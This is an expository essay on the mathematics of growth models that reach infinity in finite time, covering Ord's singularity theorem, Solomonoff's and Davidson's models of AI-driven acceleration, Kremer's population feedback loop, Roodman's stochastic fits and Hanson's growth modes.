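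If the generation time is fixed and each loop adds a finite amount f(A) to A, then A cannot become infinite, because only finitely many loops fit in before any given date. The same is true if the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum. With f(A) = A², a value of 10 becomes 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. This growth is double-exponential, whereas the solution of the differential equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity in finite time. Bellina and colleagues observed the same difference between continuous and stepwise models of innovation.

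A stepwise process can still have a pole if its loops keep getting shorter. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth loop and ΔAₙ the amount it adds. Ord's Singularity Theorem states that A has a pole if and only if two conditions hold:

- The durations T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

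If the durations of the loops add up to infinity, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a fixed level however many loops finish. If the durations have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many loops finish by a finite date, and A grows past every level by then.

The conditions are independent, so a huge gain in each loop cannot make up for loops that shorten too slowly. Durations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. Ord gives an example with these durations that has no pole, even though every loop multiplies A by 2^A. His second example has loops that last 1/n^1.01, just short enough for a finite sum, and it does have a pole, even though the nth loop adds only 1/n.

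The example also shows that a process with a pole can at first grow far more slowly than one without. If both start from A = 1, the process without a pole reaches a number with more than 600 digits in its first four loops, which take about two units of time. By then, the process with a pole has reached only about 3, and its pole is still nearly 100 units of time away.

Ord illustrates the theorem with an idea from *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, by the early AI researcher Solomonoff (1985). Suppose that AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. As with the population that doubled in 1,000 years, then 500, then 250, these times have a finite sum, here 4 years, so the pole comes at the end of year 4.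 For the twentieth doubling, the AI systems would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes.

As Ord recounts, Moravec showed that machine speeds can reach infinity in finite time without doubling each generation. It is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first, but not n times as fast.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and concludes that the default is growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Yakovenko similarly uses the human lifespan to explain the bend in the population curve.

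The argument depends on a minimum delay, however. If growth today depends on the value of A exactly T years ago, growth over the next T years depends only on values that A has already reached, which are finite. A therefore stays finite throughout that period, then throughout the next one, and so on forever. Ichida studies spread-out delays, where growth depends on a memory of all past values, with older values counting less. If growth is the pth power of this memory, there is a pole whenever p is above 1, however quickly or slowly the memory fades.

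Ichida's equation differs because its memory includes values from a moment ago. If it excluded the most recent month or year, there would again be a minimum delay and no pole. The shortest delay therefore matters more than the average one. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, but a single average for each company would not be enough to apply his theorem.

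### Rising growth rates and shrinking doubling times

Suppose that a quantity A grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord points out that if the growth rate keeps rising by the same amount each month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. This outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. It satisfies dA/dt = f(A) with f(A) proportional to A√(ln A), which grows more slowly than A ln A.

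If the three growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% a month are for equally spaced moments, they rule out a single power law. On a power law, 1/g falls by equal amounts over equal intervals. It is 10 months at 10% growth and 5 months at 20%, so it would be zero at the third moment, and the growth rate would be infinite instead of the actual 30%.

Doubling times give a more general test. If the mth doubling takes Dₘ years, the pole comes after D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + … years, provided this sum is finite. Under a power law with r above 1, each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the sum is finite. The fraction is one half for r = 2 and about 93% for r = 1.1.

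If the time taken by the mth doubling is proportional to 1/m, there is no pole, because the total time grows without limit. For example, if the first doublings take 10 years, 5, 3.3 and 2.5, the first hundred take 52 years and the first million take 144. The A ln A equation eventually produces this pattern. If the time is instead proportional to 1/m² and the first doubling takes 10 years, growth reaches a pole after 16.4 years.

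Steadily declining doubling times must therefore shrink faster than 1/m to produce a pole, but this is not sufficient, because 1/(m ln m) shrinks slightly faster than 1/m and still has an infinite sum. In practice, the first few doubling times are very weak evidence of whether there is a pole. Doubling times of 10, 5 and 2.5 years suggest a pole after 20 years, while 10, 5 and 3.3 years suggest none, and the two series differ only by ten months in the third term.

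Ord warns against treating a doubling time that falls towards zero as a sign of a pole. If a loop always takes the same time but multiplies A by ever larger factors, the doubling time falls. But A would need infinitely many loops to reach infinity, and those would take infinite time.

### What survives a change of measure

Many quantities have no natural unit, and it may be unclear whether to measure them directly or by their logarithm. Ord uses the example of chess ratings. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so it is equally correct to say that their strength has improved exponentially.

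Taking logarithms preserves the pole and its date. A passes every level before a date T if and only if ln A does. Ord concludes that the choice of measure often affects whether growth is faster than exponential, but has much less effect on whether it has a pole. If A grows double-exponentially, for example, ln A grows only exponentially.

The exponent r depends on how the quantity is measured. Suppose that A follows a power law with r = 2 and grows at 2% a year, so that the pole is 50 years away. Then A² follows a power law with r = 1.5 and grows at 4% a year, and its pole is also 1/(0.5 × 0.04) = 50 years away. The logarithm, B = ln A, follows no power law, since dA/dt = kA² becomes dB/dt = ke^B. An estimate of r is therefore meaningless unless the measure is stated.

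The logarithm also hides most of the acceleration. When 1% of the original time is left, A is 100 times its starting value, but its logarithm has risen by only 4.6. Some other changes of measure remove the pole, such as converting A to a percentage score that cannot exceed 100.

### Two quantities that feed each other

In the equations so far, a single quantity speeds up its own growth. Two quantities can also reach infinity together by speeding up each other's growth, even when neither would do so alone. Suppose u grows at a rate v^p and v grows at a rate u^q, where p and q are positive. If either stayed constant, the other would grow linearly. According to *Construction and stability of blowup solutions for a non-variational semilinear parabolic system* (2016), the pair has solutions that become infinite at the same time if pq is greater than 1.

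With p = 2 and q = 1, for example, the solution is u = 12/(T − t)³ and v = 6/(T − t)². One of the links can have diminishing returns. With q = 0.5, quadrupling u only doubles the growth of v, but there is still a pole if p is above 2.

The condition pq > 1 comes from reducing the two equations to a single power law. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that, once both quantities are large, u is roughly proportional to v^((p + 1)/(q + 1)). Substituting this into the equation for v gives a power law in v alone, with exponent r = q(p + 1)/(q + 1), which is above 1 exactly when pq is above 1. *Blow-up of solutions for weakly coupled systems of complex Ginzburg-Landau equations* (2017) uses a similar comparison with a single equation to find a latest possible date for the pole.

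Solomonoff's original model is a pair of this kind, and is continuous, unlike Ord's version with 2 years, then 1, then half. One quantity is the size c of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community equal to 1. The other is the computing power x that a dollar buys. Solomonoff assumes that

- dc/dt = Rx, where R is yearly spending on AI, so cheaper computing adds more machine researchers;
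- d(ln x)/dt = ac, where a is a constant, so more researchers make computing cheaper at a faster rate.

If x were constant, c would grow linearly. Computing power per dollar would double every four years if c stayed at 1, matching the trend when Solomonoff wrote. Combining the two relationships gives dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R, and the c² term produces a pole for any positive R. Solomonoff calculates that the pole occurs 4.62, 11.11 or 21.51 years after the start for R = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. (Integrating his equation gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore increases the time to the pole less than fivefold.

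He expected hardware equal to ten thousand human brains to cost $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the pole at about 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In his equation, c reaches 10 about 14 months before the pole and 100 only six weeks before it, so the hundredfold forecast depends on the equation holding almost until the pole, where he trusted it least.

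Whether a pair of growth equations has a pole can depend on whether each quantity affects the other's growth. In a model by Kurzweil that Sandberg describes, knowledge grows faster as computing resources increase, but the resources grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of knowledge. Knowledge therefore grows double exponentially, without a pole. Sandberg questions why more knowledge would not also increase the resources, and notes that any such feedback would give the model a pole.

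In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) models knowledge as growing at a rate proportional to total computing power, plus a constant contribution from people. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, total computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge, and knowledge has a pole, meaning it reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec had started from a stronger assumption, that each advance multiplies the effect of all the others, but came to think it too optimistic because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computation.

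Economic models can combine capital and technology in the same way. In one that Sandberg describes, the growth of technology is proportional to K^β A^θ, where K is capital and A is technology, while capital grows by saving a fixed share of output. With θ = β = 0.6, neither capital nor technology reaches infinity in finite time if the other stays constant. But each raises the growth of the other, and since θ + β is above 1, both can reach infinity in finite time even if the population never grows.

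## Does a feedback between people, output and ideas explain accelerating growth?

An extrapolation is easier to trust when a known process produces the curve, because we can check the process separately and ask whether it still operates. The main candidate for explaining the long acceleration of population and output is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) modeled this loop and compared the model with population estimates going back a million years.

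### Kremer's loop

The model relies on ideas being nonrival, which means that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but every farmer can copy its design, and inventing the design takes the same effort however many farmers use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

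Let A be the level of technology and N the population. Kremer makes three assumptions:

- **Output** is A × N^(1 − s), where s is the share of income that goes to land. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and income per head is A/N^s.
- **Population** rises when income per head is above a certain level, y, and falls when it is below, as Malthus thought. In the simplest version it adjusts at once, so A/N^s always equals y and N = (A/y)^(1/s).
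- **Technology** grows at the rate gN, where g measures how inventive each person is.

Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of s. If s is one third, population rises with the cube of A, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/s times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is (g/s)N. The number of people added each year is therefore (g/s)N², a power law with a returns exponent of 2, whose solution has a pole.

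Von Foerster's group had found almost the same exponent, 2.01, by fitting a curve, but Kremer derives his from assumptions that researchers can test one at a time. The acceleration comes from the third assumption. If technology improved at a constant rate whatever the population, the first two would produce exponential growth.

The table compares recorded growth in Kremer's data with the growth his equation predicts. g/s is set to 0.67% a year per billion people so that the two agree in 1960. Recorded growth is the average rate from each date to the next estimate in his series.

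| Year | Population (millions) | Recorded growth per year | Growth from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.0027% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.11% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.18% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | 0.24% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.41% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 1.08% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 2.02% |
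| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.97% |

Between the first row and 1960, population rose about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,800-fold. That is a remarkable, though loose, match for an equation with one adjustable constant, even if the oldest figures are partly guesswork. The equation is wrong by a factor of ten in 5000 BCE, misses the Black Death, and fails after the 1960s.

The exponent of 2 is less certain than the acceleration. The economist Charles Jones objected that productivity growth had been flat or falling since the Second World War, although the population kept rising. He proposed that technology, A, grows by gNA^φ a year, where N is population and φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders new invention. Kremer's equation is the case φ = 1. If φ is 0, each invention adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the population growth rate is proportional to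 N^(2/3), and the exponent drops to 1.67.

More generally, the exponent for population is 2 − s(1 − φ). If s is one third, the exponent is above 1 whenever φ is above −2. Population growth would therefore accelerate even if ideas became much harder to find, because each improvement feeds so many more inventors.

A different equation for the same feedback can avoid the singularity. In a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, on which Kremer built, the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels. As Roodman points out, this gives double-exponential growth, which is finite at every date. Evidence that the feedback exists is therefore evidence that growth accelerates, but not that it reaches infinity at a finite date.

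Kremer also considers what happens if population takes time to respond. Technology then runs slightly ahead of population, and income per head rises slowly. If people have fewer children once they are rich enough, population growth eventually falls. This version can reproduce the slowdown that the simple one misses, but Kremer wrote it more than two decades after growth had peaked, so it only explains the slowdown after the fact.

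### Societies that could not share ideas

World history provides only one series, in which population, technology, trade and literacy all rose, so it is hard to tell which of them drove the others. Kremer's second test instead compares societies that had no contact with each other.

The comparison works because exponential growth needs no interaction between people. If two groups each grow at 1% a year, their combined population grows at 1% whether or not they interact. In Kremer's model, two equal populations that share their ideas each grow twice as fast as they would in isolation. When ideas can cross borders, even slowly, the model doesn't predict that large countries outgrow small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from all over the world.

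Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated five populations: Africa, Europe and Asia together; the Americas; Australia; Tasmania; and tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania. Kremer finds that technology and population grew faster where the initial population was larger. By about 1500, Africa, Europe and Asia were furthest ahead, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his conclusion that such facts are hard to reconcile with models in which technological change is independent of population.

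Five landmasses would fall into the predicted order by chance once in 120 times. A bigger concern is that larger landmasses also have more species to domesticate, more kinds of climate and more metal ores, any of which could produce the same ranking. The test supports an effect of size, but five cases are too few to separate the effect of the number of inventors from the effects of other features of a large territory.

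The Malthusian part of the loop has better evidence. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation and found that those with more productive land or an earlier start to farming had denser populations by 1500 but were not noticeably richer, as the theory predicts.

Even so, the loop may not explain the timing of the Industrial Revolution. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) simulated very long-run growth with a model in which more people produce more ideas and ideas allow more people. To match history, he also had to include improvements in the institutions that reward invention. In his simulations, the rising share of output paid to inventors was arguably the most important factor in the transition to modern growth. If an equation includes only population, the effect of this factor is attributed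 to the number of people.

### Roodman's alternative histories

Roodman asks whether the same pattern holds for total output, and how much of it could be due to chance. In his model, the growth rate of gross world product, Y, is cY^B plus a constant and a random shock at every moment. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. B is the returns exponent minus 1, so the returns exponent is 1.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%.

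The shocks matter because their effects last. If someone invents the wheel a thousand years earlier, output and its growth are both higher from then on. Roodman ran the fitted model twenty times from 10,000 BCE. Output became infinite before 3000 BCE in one run, while in others it was still finite in 5000 CE. Across all possible runs, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 1527.

When he starts from actual 2019 output instead, his forecast is 2047, give or take 16 years. The margin is this narrow because the model infers the growth rate from the level of output. Leaving aside the constant and the shocks, a pole 28 years away with B = 0.55 requires growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, in 2019. Output had actually doubled since 2000, growing by 3.7% a year. If we keep his exponent but start from the observed growth rate, the pole moves back to about 2068. The 16-year margin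 therefore leaves out an error of about 20 years that was already visible when he made the forecast.

Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Roodman fitted the model to the same data. In a second, more demanding check, he refits the model using only the data before a given date, predicts the next observation, and finds the true value's percentile in the predicted distribution. If the model is right, 14 such percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, in no particular order.

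Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. If the model were correct, three consecutive results this high would occur among the 14 observations only about 1% of the time. This departure from the model is easy to miss on a graph covering 12,000 years, where the Industrial Revolution looks like a ripple. All four observations since 1990 were low. Roodman concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

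Roodman thinks steady growth is the greater puzzle for theory. Robert Solow's standard model from the 1950s produces steady growth by assuming that technology and labour grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. Roodman lets output feed back into every input and finds that steady growth almost never occurs, and that each input instead either becomes infinite or decays towards zero.

He illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Suppose that over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to every input for each unit of yearly output. All inputs then rise from 1 to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, inputs rise to 6 and output to 36, and in the one after that, to 42 and 1,764. If technology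 had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation, to 2, 4 and 8.

### What broke the loop

Growth has not followed this pattern since the late 19th century. Average income in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, Tom Davidson argues that the demographic transition ended the feedback from output to population. From about 1880, people in the richest countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children. Higher output still led to more capital and better technology, but no longer to more workers, and the feedback through capital and technology alone was too weak to keep growth accelerating.

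Davidson draws on semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones introduced in 1995, to explain why growth became steady. The theory's central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances.

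Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, technology therefore grows at λn/β. With λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, the number of researchers must grow by 4% a year to sustain 2% growth in technology. If their number stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate halves in 25 years.

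The equation explains why a growing number of researchers has produced only steady growth. It also predicts that growth will slow this century as populations stop expanding. In 2021 Davidson estimated a probability of about 75% that theories of this kind correctly explain the modern period.

One difficulty is that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, as Roodman notes, while growth in income per head hardly changed. The theory can allow for this if the share of people doing research rose fast enough to compensate. It broadly did in recent decades, but it would be a coincidence for the two trends to offset each other for two centuries. Constant growth also requires the number of researchers to grow at a constant rate, and the theory doesn't explain why it would.

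Other explanations also have problems. Many growth models give steady growth only if a parameter has exactly the right value, and the slightest change in that value sends growth towards infinity or zero. Davidson discusses a model by Pietro Peretto that avoids this because new firms keep appearing, which spreads research more thinly across firms. But in this model, the number of firms grows faster than the population, and a ban on new firms would make output infinite in finite time.

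A break in the feedback loop is therefore the best available explanation of why growth stopped accelerating, but it has not been well tested. The evidence for it comes from a single transition, and economists developed the explanation after seeing the result.

### Closing the loop with machines

Davidson expects that AI systems able to replace people in research and production would restart the acceleration, because more output would again pay for more researchers, in the form of machines. He defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, and judges it plausible but far from certain by 2100. He also considers stagnation highly plausible.

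Ord sets out the algebra in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent in Jones's equation is 1 − β, which is below 1. If AI does the research, the amount of labour is L = CA, where C is computing power. Substituting this gives

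dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is constant, this is a power law with r = 1 + λ − β. It has a pole when λ > β, that is, when the extra labour from better software outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

If λ = 0.75, a doubling of efficiency doubles AI labour, which increases research output by 68%. With β = 0.5, the greater difficulty of finding new ideas offsets part of this increase, and the growth rate rises by 19% with each doubling. With β = 1, the growth rate falls by 16% with each doubling. If efficiency is doubling every year when AI takes over, it reaches the pole after 5.8 years with β = 0.5. With β = 1 there is no pole, and the growth rate has halved by then.

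The human loop can be written in the same form, because the result depends on how much research labour a 1% gain in A brings. The first row below assumes that land receives a third of income, as in Kremer's example.

| Who does the research | Extra labour from a 1% gain in A | r | r if λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 | r if λ = 0.75 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, when food limits population | 3% | 1 + 3λ − β | 2.75 | 2.25 |
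| A fixed number of people | none | 1 − β | 0.5 | 0 |
| AI on a fixed stock of computers | 1% | 1 + λ − β | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Davidson argues that we should expect the machine loop to produce accelerating growth by default because the Malthusian loop did. The table is a reason for caution, because the Malthusian loop accelerates under either value of β but the machine loop accelerates under only one. A stands for different technologies in different rows, and farming technology and software may have very different values of λ and β, but that is also a reason not to apply the historical result to the machine loop.

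The machine loop is stronger if AI also increases the supply of computers. If each 1% gain in efficiency earns enough to buy 0.4% more computing power, AI labour rises by 1.4%, and r in the last column goes from 0.75 to 1.05, just enough for a pole. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a general model with both effects. In a technological loop, research and automation in one field raise the productivity of research in others. In an economic loop, higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

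Their simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI, reaches a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They call the simulation simple, and the six-year figure comes from one set of inputs, with no probability attached. Tasks that resist automation don't prevent a singularity in their model, as long as automation spreads to other tasks fast enough.

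The calibration is the weak point, because λ and β are hard to measure and their ratio depends on what counts as research effort. One approach uses Jones's steady state, in which technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. If software efficiency had grown by 60% a year while the number of researchers grew by 40%, λ/β would be 1.5, and automating research would lead to a pole. But AI researchers also need computers to run experiments. If we counted computers as part of research effort, and total effort had grown by 100% a year, λ/β would be 0.6 and there would be no pole.

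Trammell and Korinek review economic models of full automation and find that machines able to make more machines without workers would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. Automating research alone might not. For example, if a stock of machines produces a third of its own value each year, its owners reinvest half of this, and 5% of the stock wears out, the stock grows by about 12% a year.

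This growth is exponential. If people keep improving the machines at a steady rate, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, but output still doesn't become infinite in a finite time. That would happen only if a larger stock of machines also sped up the improvements.

Ord adds that at a pole in this kind of model, the amount of AI labour would become infinite but its level of ability would stay fixed, because A measures efficiency, not intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but there is still no theory of growth in intelligence.

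### Looking for signs in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such an acceleration had begun. He argued that whether it happens depends on how easily computing and other capital can replace conventional inputs such as labour. If they replace labour easily enough, capital should receive a growing share of income, and productivity growth should speed up. He tested these and several other predictions against mostly US economic data. Most of the tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

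His results are good evidence that no economy-wide acceleration was under way in the data he used. They are weaker evidence on whether one could start, because better AI would change how easily workers can be replaced. The early signs can also be faint. If capital replaces labour fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1.5, where 1 would leave income shares unchanged) and capital per worker grows by 2% a year, capital's share of income would take about a century to rise from 35% to 52%. Such figures would show little sign of a sudden improvement in AI before it happened.

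J. Storrs Hall raises a more basic objection in Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust*. He claims that nearly every real mechanism of growth is exponential. He thinks that when something grows faster than exponentially, the cause is usually external, as when investors copy one another and put money into a rising market. Hall expected this to happen in AI once its abilities passed some threshold and attracted mainstream investors. Growth would speed up while the money flowed in, then settle into a faster exponential or end as a bubble.

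Hall is right that something that only copies itself grows exponentially. But Kremer's feedback loop involves only people having children and inventing things, and it still produces faster-than-exponential growth because each process raises the rate of the other. Whether technology counts as an external cause of this growth depends on whether the system is defined as the population alone or as the population and its technology together.

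His point about investors does bear on the economic loop in Davidson and Halperin's model, which assumes that higher output pays for more research. If investors are paying in advance, out of wealth that AI did not create, computing power can grow very fast for a time without this loop. Rapid growth in computing therefore supports their model only to the extent that AI's output is paying for it.

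## Was past growth one accelerating curve or several separate regimes?

Kremer and Roodman each describe thousands of years of growth with one equation whose constants never change. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Growth since the Industrial Revolution has been far faster than anything earlier. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that this could come from continuous acceleration or from a fundamentally new mode of growth, in which case another, still faster mode could follow.

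### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson used a series of world output compiled by the economist Brad De Long, and replaced its oldest figures with newer ones based partly on genetics. The series has 54 estimates and starts about two million years ago, with some 10,000 people. Hanson fitted a sum of exponential curves to these estimates. The fastest-growing curve is negligible at first but eventually outgrows the others. The growth rate of the total therefore stays nearly constant for a long time, rises as a faster-growing curve becomes the largest, and is then nearly constant again.

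IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives Hanson's account of the first such change. Over about two million years, hunter-gatherers increased from 10,000 to 4 million, doubling about every 250,000 years. About 10,000 years ago, a few of them settled to farm. The number of farmers doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and they soon made up most of the world's population.

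A sum of four exponentials fits the output series with an average error of 1.8%. But one of the four, which doubles every 58 years and is the largest from 1730 to 1903, matches no obvious kind of economy. Hanson thinks it appears only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a simple sum allows. In the version he prefers, an old mode x and a new mode y combine as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is the ordinary sum when a = 1. Larger values of a make the switch between modes more abrupt, and values close to 0 spread it over a long time. This version needs only three exponentials and has an average error of 1.7%.

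| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth in output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | does not apply |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150-fold | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250-fold | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold | over 590-fold by 2000 |

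The first row describes the largest animal brains in the fossil record, which Hanson includes for comparison. The fitted a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes that change abrupt. Hanson explains this by saying that hunting and farming competed for land and labour. For the change to industry, a is only 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming, so the old and new modes grew together. On this fit, industry overtakes the older economy only in 2020, which is why world output was still doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

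The best hyperbola has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. Comparing its error with that of the exponentials gives the exponentials an advantage, because they have more adjustable constants. Each exponential needs a starting size and a growth rate, so four of them have eight constants, as does Hanson's preferred version, while a hyperbola has at most three.

Forecasts are a fairer test. Using only data up to 1900, the four-exponential sum predicts 35-fold growth in output over the 20th century, and the preferred version predicts 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. Neither version has been as accurate since. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the sum implies growth of about 2.4-fold and the preferred version about 2.7-fold.

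### A staircase that looks like a hyperbola

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially doubles every 200,000 years. After every eight doublings, its growth rate increases by a factor of 100, and this continues forever.

| Mode | Doubling time | Length of the mode | Value at its start | Time left until the value is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 years | 1.6 million years | 1 | 1,616,162 years |
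| 2 | 2,000 years | 16,000 years | 256 | 16,162 years |
| 3 | 20 years | 160 years | 65,536 | 162 years |
| 4 | 10 weeks | 19 months | 16.8 million | 1.6 years |

Growth within each mode is exponential, but whenever the time left falls by a factor of 100, the quantity grows by a factor of 256. The hyperbola C/(T − t)^1.2 does the same, so it can pass through the start of every mode. A higher hyperbola of the same shape, drawn through the middle of the steps, stays within a factor of four of the quantity, which grows 17-million-fold in the first three modes. On a graph covering all of history, this hyperbola and the series of exponential modes would look much alike.

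The growth rates of Hanson's fitted modes rise in the same way. From hunting to industry, the growth rate doubled about 15 times while output doubled 16 or 17 times. A power law with a returns exponent of about 1.9, close to Kremer's 2, would connect these steps.

Separate growth regimes and a single accelerating curve may have the same cause. Commenting on Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objects that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, means the seeds of every economic revolution were present from the start. If industry doubles every 15 years and supported the equivalent of two billion people in 1903, it would have supported one person in about 1440 and a fraction of a person before that. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode becomes possible only once the economy is large enough, or that the number of chances to discover one grows with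 the size of the economy. The second idea is Kremer's feedback applied to rare, very large inventions. Evidence that more people produce more ideas therefore doesn't show whether growth accelerates smoothly or in steps.

### A pole or one more step

If the series of modes in the example never ends, the quantity has a pole, because the modes last a finite time in total while their combined gains are unlimited. Hanson thinks it would be unreasonable to expect an infinite series of modes, but that one more is plausible. On his reading, growth would jump to a higher rate and stay there, whereas a hyperbola requires infinitely many doublings before a fixed date.

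Hanson estimates the next mode by assuming that it will speed up growth by about as much as an earlier one did. His preferred version gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the four-exponential sum gives a range of 18 days to four years. The difference depends largely on whether he counts the Industrial Revolution as one big speed-up or two smaller ones. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), the December 2000 version, says only that the data "weakly" suggest a mode with a doubling time of days within the next century.

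Later statements of the forecast vary. Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson as saying that a 60- to 250-fold speed-up would take the world economy from doubling in 15 years to doubling in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range is closer to the result of dividing the 6.3-year doubling time from his preferred fit, but the economy has never grown that fast.

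The date of the next mode is even less certain. If the industrial mode had ended after output grew by as much as it did in the hunting or farming mode, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Comparing the industrial mode with the growth of brains gives 2072, and a different way of counting growth within a mode gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

The change would be quick. In Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson says that each past transition took less than one doubling time of the old mode, which would now be about 15 years. Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* suggests five years. In the example in his paper, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, say from 4% to 4.24%. Six years later, the economy is growing by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years.

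Hanson's forecast is hard to refute in advance because he expects steady growth until a few years before the jump. Several decades of steady growth do count against a hyperbola, which should already be steepening. Hanson is also extrapolating from only three speed-ups, one of which is a change from growth in brain size to growth in population.

### What we know about growth before 1700

To choose between the two readings, we need to know how the growth rate changed between the start of farming and about 1700. The rate rises throughout this period on a hyperbola but stays constant in Hanson's farming mode. Kremer and Hanson used almost the same figures for the period. Kremer, and later De Long, took population estimates from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

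McEvedy and Jones joked in their atlas that they hadn't pulled their figures out of the sky, or at least not often. Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's numbers for the period between 10,000 BCE and 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015) reports that serious population estimates differ by a factor of three for the Roman Empire under Augustus, and that estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of 20. Book and Sword also says that works like the atlas tend to assume exponential growth and choose numbers to match. If so, a steady growth rate in those numbers isn't evidence that actual growth was steady.

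Output estimates for early periods don't provide a separate check. De Long calculated income per head from population growth, using a relationship that seems to hold when people are poor, so errors in the population figures carry over into his output figures.

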